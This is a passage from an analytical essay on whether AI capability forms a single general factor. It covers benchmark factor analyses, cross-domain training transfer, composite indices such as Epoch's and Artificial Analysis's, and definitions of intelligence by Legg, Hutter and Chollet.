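Kearns also tested how well each method predicts scores on a new task. He withheld one task at a time, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how scores on that task related to the estimated capabilities, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. About 70% of the gap between the structured model and principal components comes from a single task. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if the two methods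 were equally likely to win each task, it would win at least that many 18% of the time. Kearns's own test found no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.637).

When model size alone was used to predict the withheld tasks, the average error was more than twice as large as with the principal components. If the general factor reflected only size, size should have predicted nearly as well as the components did, because the first component accounted for at least 73% of the variance every time.

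### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

Mixing models from different years strengthens the general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect with 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance, and still accounted for 77% after he removed each benchmark's trend over time.

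The trend explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark, so release date strengthens the general factor without fully accounting for it. Release date is only a proxy for everything developers improved between releases, so controlling for it does not show whether they improved one ability or many.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor peaked in 2023–2024 and then weakened. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four of the benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

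| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, companies took the same approach during the peak, building larger models and training them on more data. Then they began to specialize, and some released *reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

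The last row is almost no evidence for a decline, because random numbers in a table of four models and four tests would typically give a first component with about 60% of the variance. Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, which would suggest a second factor under the Kaiser rule of counting eigenvalues above 1. But the eigenvalues for four tests must add up to 4, and a first component with 64% of the variance takes up 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the second. He probably mixed two formulas for the variance, which inflates eigenvalues by a third when there are only four models. The corrected value is 1.41, which is still above 1, but random numbers would usually pass that threshold too. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to establish a second factor, and parallel analysis found only one factor in the two middle periods.

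The fall from 92% to 80% was calculated from eight models in the earlier period and seven in the later one. Krakauer argues that newer models being better can't explain the fall, because there is little time for such a trend within one period. However, the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so the trend had more time to strengthen the general factor in the earlier period. Average scores across the five benchmarks had also risen from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the maximum, models differ less on a test, and its correlations with other tests usually weaken.

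Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and repeated the analysis at each step. The first component always accounted for more than 90% of the variance, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He rightly notes that the older models dominate this cumulative table and hide recent changes. The general factor may have weakened among the newest models, but it would take many more new models to show it.

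When the first, general component was removed, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, without that component, a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another, which is a further argument for specialization.

But the average correlation of −0.24 is no evidence of a trade-off, because arithmetic alone produces almost the same number. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model's five differences from its own average must add up to zero, so a model that scores above its average on some tests must score below it on others. If these differences vary across models by the same amount on every test, the average correlation between tests must be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25.

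Pairs of tests varied around that average. The remaining parts of the MATH and GPQA Diamond scores correlated at 0.59, and those of GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. The same two pairs also had the highest correlations after Krakauer removed the time trend. There may be one group factor for very hard problems and another for routine step-by-step work, although together they could explain at most the 10% of variance that the first component leaves over.

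### Training in one subject and testing in others

Experiments that change an ability are much easier to run on models than on people. Researchers can copy a model exactly, train the copy on mathematics, and compare it with the original on other tests. Every score should improve if the training raises a single ability that underlies them all, but only the mathematics score should improve if the abilities are separate.

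Most of the recent experiments of this kind use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of response that led to correct answers.

Some gains from training spread to other domains. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on algorithmic puzzles improved by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Another copy of the model, trained on games, remained poor at games but improved by 21.8% in algebra. A single underlying ability would not easily explain why training on games helped with algebra more than with games.

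Gains from training also spread unevenly across domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in any of four domains raised a model's score in mathematics, while its scores in logic and puzzles hardly changed after training in other domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that mathematics, programming and science benefited from training in other domains, but logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed their own data. The paper attributes this to the large amount of mathematics, programming and science in the original training text, which means almost any reinforcement learning can bring out what the model has already learned. If so, a gain in mathematics after training on science does not necessarily mean that the model has acquired a new general ability.

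The results do not all agree. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.07% to 24.08% but made the model worse at programming.

The choice of model accounts for some of the disagreement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, and tested both models on 18 benchmarks. The table shows six of the results, in per cent.

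| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

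Fourteen of the 18 benchmarks tested something other than mathematics. Qwen improved on eight of these and Gemma on four. On eight of them, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Some of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance, but Qwen's gain of nearly 12 points in planning and its loss of 8 points in tool use are large enough to distinguish from it.

Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training also improved its mathematics. It scored 33.1% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, after training on mathematics alone, and 46.2% after training on both subjects. Its score for following instructions fell further, to 56.7%.

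The pattern fits neither a single ability that rises everywhere nor a set of unrelated abilities. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training changes which strategies a model tends to use. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after the mathematics training, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, for example, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used only binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. Such a change helps on tasks where the more common strategy works and hurts on tasks that need one the model now rarely uses.

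This account resembles Thomson's sampling theory, with strategies in place of his small mental elements. It also helps explain why the results depend on the model, since different models start out tending to use different strategies. But Cheng and colleagues examined the strategies of only one model, so the account is tentative.

Training a model to imitate worked solutions, rather than rewarding its own correct answers, produced a much sharper contrast. It raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME from 14.3% to 63.0%, but lowered its programming score from 29.4% to 18.8%, its instruction-following score from 66.2% to 22.0%, and its score on a set of science questions from 42.2% to zero. The model probably hadn't forgotten all its science. The test cut off long answers, and the worked solutions may have taught the model to reason at length before answering. Still, the result shows that training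 can easily separate scores that usually rise together.

The subject of the training questions can also be a poor guide to what a model learns. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that students generally improved at mathematics even when the teacher guided them only through programming or science questions. Changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject. The teacher may pass on general habits of reasoning along with the subject matter. If so, a developer who buys data for one subject could improve a model in several.

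### Removing one subject from the data

Another way to test whether abilities are separate is to leave a subject out of a model's training. If the model's score falls only in that subject, knowledge of the subject is separable from the model's other knowledge. Any score the model still earns in that subject must come from something other than training on it.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published such a comparison for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to let anyone download the model's parameters, and it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed this material from both an intermediate stage of training on general text and reinforcement learning. It kept ordinary programming tasks in both stages.

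Moonshot then tested how well the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to find a way to run code of its own choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, while the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

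The 9.5-point drop is evidence of separable knowledge, because the two versions differed in whether their training included the attack material. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version, trained without this material, still scored 47.7 points above K3, so it kept 83% of the 57.2-point gain. Percentage points may understate the loss, because scores near the maximum are hard to raise. On a logistic scale like the one Kearns used, the released version kept about 73% of the gain.

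Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed, which supports a general component. That component may be much narrower than a general factor across all benchmarks. Finding and exploiting a flaw requires reading code, writing programs and correcting mistakes over many steps, and Moonshot kept the data that teach these skills. These skills could form a group factor for programming that contributes little to scores in law or medicine. Moonshot may also have missed some relevant material when it removed data.

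The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro also fits the contingent world. Maier reports that the new model had much more reinforcement learning, which covered hundreds of kinds of task, so its improvement could reflect a gain in one ability or in hundreds. K3 gives reason to doubt that models with strong general scores are always good at hacking. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking.

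A fuller test would compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro on many subjects. If the cuts lowered the hacking score but left the scores for ordinary programming, mathematics and law unchanged, they removed specific knowledge. If the other scores fell too, the model had also learned something more general from the attack material.

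## Composite indices: how one capability score is computed

A *composite index* is a single number computed from a model's results on many benchmarks. An organization can use one to rank models without knowing whether their scores correlate because of one ability, model size or spending. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, whereas the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. The two methods differ in how they handle missing scores, very easy tests and changes over time.

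### A curve that turns capability into a score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch index. It is a simple form of *item response theory*, a family of models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. Examiners use such models to compare students who sat different exams. Here AI models take the place of students, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*:

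expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

This is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0% to 100%. With a slope of 1, it gives the following scores.

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of capability adds 23 percentage points, and the next adds 15. For a model four units above that difficulty, another unit adds only about one point, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between very strong models.

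The slope describes how quickly scores change around the middle of the curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the published scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to rise about 35 points on the index for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but only about 13 points for the same change on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for distinguishing two models near 145, while WeirdML covers a wider range of the index.

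### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose that three models have taken some of two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | Not tested | 73% |

If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, the old model's capability is 0 and the middle model's is 2. The middle model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. The new model's capability is one unit above that, at 4. It is therefore four units ahead of the old model, although the two have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 98% for the new model on the easy benchmark and 5% for the old model on the hard one.

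The comparison depends on the middle model. If it had scored 38% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall to about 2.5 and the new model's estimated capability to about 3.5, even though the new model's own score would be the same.

Real data have many such links, so each one matters less. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, enough to fill about a fifth of the table. They left out models with three scores or fewer. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

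The scores alone can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units is worth about 24 index points. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 15% better than one at 130.

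In 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates these numbers. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It produces a range of plausible values for each model rather than a single best fit. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is little help in estimating how far the model's capability is below or above the benchmark's difficulty.

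### A weighted average

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, introduced in October 2026, gives equal weight to four categories (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index uses no curve or estimated difficulties.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
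| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out tasks across several business programs | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
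| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions (10%) and avoid wrong guesses (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

Raschka, who tracks the index, illustrates the calculation with Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The average of the four is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0.

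In a weighted average, a rise of ten percentage points on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the total, whatever the starting score. With the logistic curve, the same rise counts for more near the top or bottom of the scale. A simple average is more transparent, but it requires every model to take every test.

A benchmark's influence also depends on how much its scores vary between models, as well as its stated weight. If every model scored between 60% and 65% on a test, that test would hardly affect the ranking, even with a large weight. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's choice of scale affects this variation. The benchmark gives models ratings like those of chess players, based partly on comparisons between two models' work. Artificial Analysis then converts a rating of 500 to 0% and 2,500 to 100%. Using a narrower range of ratings would make the same differences between models count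 for more.

Changing the component benchmarks can change an index's results considerably. Version 5 added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose developer releases its parameters or plans to) grew from 3 points to 12. Some of that increase may reflect harder tests, which leave more room for scores to differ. At the same time, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

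A model's score also depends on how much computation it is allowed to use. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at its launch with 58 points, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. At its lowest effort setting, Opus scored 35 and cost about a tenth as much per task. That 23-point drop was larger than the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model.

### What an index does better than a benchmark

Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to *saturate* within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Very hard benchmarks fail to separate weaker models. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. An index that links easy benchmarks to hard ones can compare models over a much longer period than any single test can.

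Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a 14-point gain would raise a model's score from 25% to about 86%, which helps explain why tests quickly become too easy.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. The score was above the trend for reasoning models, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is only one data point.

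Combining many results also reduces the effect of luck on any one test, but the remaining uncertainty still matters between the top models. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, but a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. "More capable" here means a higher *C*, so these probabilities don't cover doubts about whether the benchmarks measure the right things.

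Another way to test the index is to see whether it predicts a measure it doesn't include. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested the relationship on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the combined score carries more information than a typical benchmark, although many of METR's tasks involve programming, as do many of the benchmarks in the index.

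If an index allows missing tests, a model can get a general score based on only a few results. That score rests on the assumption that the model would do about as well on the tests it hasn't taken. If all its results are in programming, the score may measure programming skill rather than general capability.

### Anthropic's search for acceleration

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index, sometimes called AECI, to look for signs that progress is speeding up, which could mean that AI systems had begun to make AI research much faster. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documents, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

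In April 2026 Anthropic published a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company fitted a trend of two straight lines that met at an earlier model, and compared their slopes. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times as fast) when the lines met at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3 times as fast) when they met at Claude Opus 4.6.

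Moving the point where the two trend lines meet more than doubled the estimated speed-up. Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, so an error of three points in one score changes the yearly rate by 18 points. The slopes are therefore much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good than of any particular new rate of progress.

Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, fitted a single line to the scores of eight earlier models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. We would expect this if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, but Opus 4.7 came out too soon afterwards for its score to rule out a faster trend.

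*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives more recent scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the post in response to an OpenAI proposal that developers set limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The values in his charts appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

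| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 |
| Strongest internal model | November | 186.3 |

The released Fable models gained 9.5 points in about five months, a rate of 23 points a year, compared with 13.6 for the earlier line. The unreleased model is further ahead still. The comparison is rough because it uses two endpoints and assumes that Anthropic did not rescale its index or change its benchmarks much between them.

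Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but 凤凰网 reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

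Kaplan also argues that an index would be harder to manipulate than loss. If a limit gave developers a reason to make their models look weak, they could worsen the loss without customers ever noticing. To lower a score based on useful tasks, they would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily check an index made mostly of internal benchmarks. Kaplan recommends using loss and an index together with other measures, such as how far AI has taken over AI research, and giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models.

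### The assumption of a single capability

Ho and colleagues say that their method assumes one number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They chose this assumption because it was the simplest to test.

The assumption works fairly well. Predictions from the single number accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But some of the errors line up with developers, which random noise would not do. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted while Gemini models did better. The first component in Epoch AI's data also leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

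A single number can be useful despite such errors, as long as readers don't treat it as a prediction about every task. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. The index is best suited to broad comparisons between general-purpose models.

### The choice of benchmarks

Suppose a model scores 160 in programming and 150 in everything else. If all the benchmarks carry about the same amount of information, its overall score will be roughly 155 when half of them test programming and about 152.5 when a quarter do. The statistical method estimates how difficult each benchmark is, but it can't determine how much programming a general index should include.

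In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 when Epoch AI first scored it. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. An index with more software tests could therefore reverse the order without any error in the calculation.

The gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 also depends on the version of the index. It was ten points on Epoch AI's, from 164 to 174, but only 4.8 on Anthropic's. Part of the difference may come from revisions to Epoch AI's method between the two scores, since GPT-6 Astra's score moved from 166 to 169 in that time. Adding the same three points to Fable 5.1's score would still leave a gain of seven on Epoch AI's index, well above 4.8.

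Spearman would reply that the choice of tests matters little if there are enough of them and they are varied. This is a good defence of the broad trend, since replacing a few of 41 benchmarks should not make a model from 2023 look better than one from 2026. The argument is weaker for the order of the leading models, whose scores are often only two or three points apart.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Developers can train for widely used benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

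### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

To say that progress has sped up, we have to compare the sizes of recent and earlier gains. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability allows this. Each degree on a thermometer represents the same increase in temperature, but each mark on a mathematics test does not represent the same increase in ability. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

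The logistic curve only appears to solve this problem. It places scores of 50%, 73% and 88% one unit apart, but that equal spacing comes from the curve itself. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, ten index points always multiply the ratio of marks won to marks lost by about eight, so the units have a definite meaning in terms of benchmark scores. Equal steps may still not be equal improvements in capability. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently.

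He considers the choice of curve fairly minor because a different one would change the broad picture little. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, which does not measure the gaps between them. His main concern is that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. If real progress were slowing but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still climb from low scores to high ones on each new test, and progress could look steady.

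The Epoch method can distinguish this case from real progress by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark. This works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the data show only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

Two scales can rank the same models in the same order, yet show steady progress on one and accelerating progress on the other. Epoch AI says that, when it launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If the best model's score rises from 130 to 140, 150 and 160 in successive years, progress on the index is steady. But if the first model has a time horizon of one hour, the next three have horizons of about 4, 16 and 64 hours, so the yearly gain in hours quadruples each time.

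Epoch AI calls its scale linear, but adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on the index, on the logarithm of METR's time horizon and on a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The paper found no sign of acceleration on an index made from WeirdML.

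Agreement between three measures is better evidence than an acceleration in one. Lewis replies that the measures may share the same distortion, since researchers choose both the benchmarks and METR's tasks with current models in mind. All three also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on such conditions. Progress plausibly sped up in the areas that developers trained for, while its speed elsewhere is unclear. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change.

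A more recent disagreement supports Lewis's point that the answer depends on the measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to 凤凰网, the Epoch index has not sped up nearly as much. The two results could both be right, since loss and benchmark performance are different quantities, but the sevenfold figure shouldn't be read as a measure of AI capability in general.

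The objection doesn't apply to every claim about speed. If one developer takes ten months to go from 150 to 160 and another takes twenty, the first is faster over that range on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Rescaling this way changes the size of the gap between the two scores but not the dates on which each developer reached them. The comparison works only for developers that pass through the same range. It can't be made for the best score in the world, which passes through each level only once.

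## General intelligence as breadth or as speed of learning

Many AI researchers use *general intelligence* to mean *generality*, the breadth of tasks that one system can do. Others use it to mean how quickly a system learns something new. Both are properties of a single system, so they would make sense even if only one AI existed. By contrast, a general factor describes how scores vary across many systems, and a composite index places systems on a scale that depends on a particular collection of benchmarks.

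### Reward in every computable environment

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known formal definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* is anything that acts, whether a program or a person.

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and keeps the coins if it is right. The agent does not know at first whether the coins are fair. If they are, it should always guess one head, but if they are heavily biased, it should notice this and change its guess.

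The formula adds up the agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

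Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 13-bit environment 1/8,192. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the first therefore adds about 500 times as much to its score as one that earns all of it in the second. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would get a very low score because it earned high rewards in one fairly complex environment and could do nothing in the rest. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude program that just remembers which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

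Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance in many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The objection has some force, since a simple environment need not be important. Under these weights, an agent gets far more credit for learning to alternate between two buttons than for learning to run a hospital.

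The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But even a ten-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because that requires knowing the shortest program that describes each environment. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of these run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. We can therefore keep finding shorter programs without knowing whether we have reached the shortest. For this reason, Legg and Hutter offered a definition rather than a test. Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and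 acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter's definition combines breadth with speed of learning, because an agent that learns slowly can miss rewards while it learns. They note that an agent may solve a hard problem immediately just because it has experience, or eventually just by trying every possibility. They conclude that intelligence lies in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

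### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet made this speed of adaptation central to his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes *skill*, or how well a system does a task, from intelligence, or *skill-acquisition efficiency*. Suppose two programs both win 80% of their games at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. A program whose designers had built in a winning strategy would get little credit for intelligence, because it had little left to learn.

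Chollet distrusts ordinary benchmarks because a developer can raise a model's score in a subject by buying more training data, even if the model learns no faster. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his paper, praises his definition of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. For example, people might call a doctor intelligent for making difficult diagnoses even if she has stopped learning.

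Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has not prepared for. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, and the organisers keep some of them secret.

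ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes as well as on finishing the levels, because each action gives the player more experience of the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation behind the tests tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat.

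### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

By March 2026, The Decoder considered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated, largely because of the software that developers had built around their models. Progress was slower in ARC Prize's annual competition, which limits how much computation an entry can use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. Untrained people can solve all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a system by Yi-Chia Chen reached 91.25% in the results of December 4, 2026.

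Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The human figure is 100%, since people can complete every game.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard test | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
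| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

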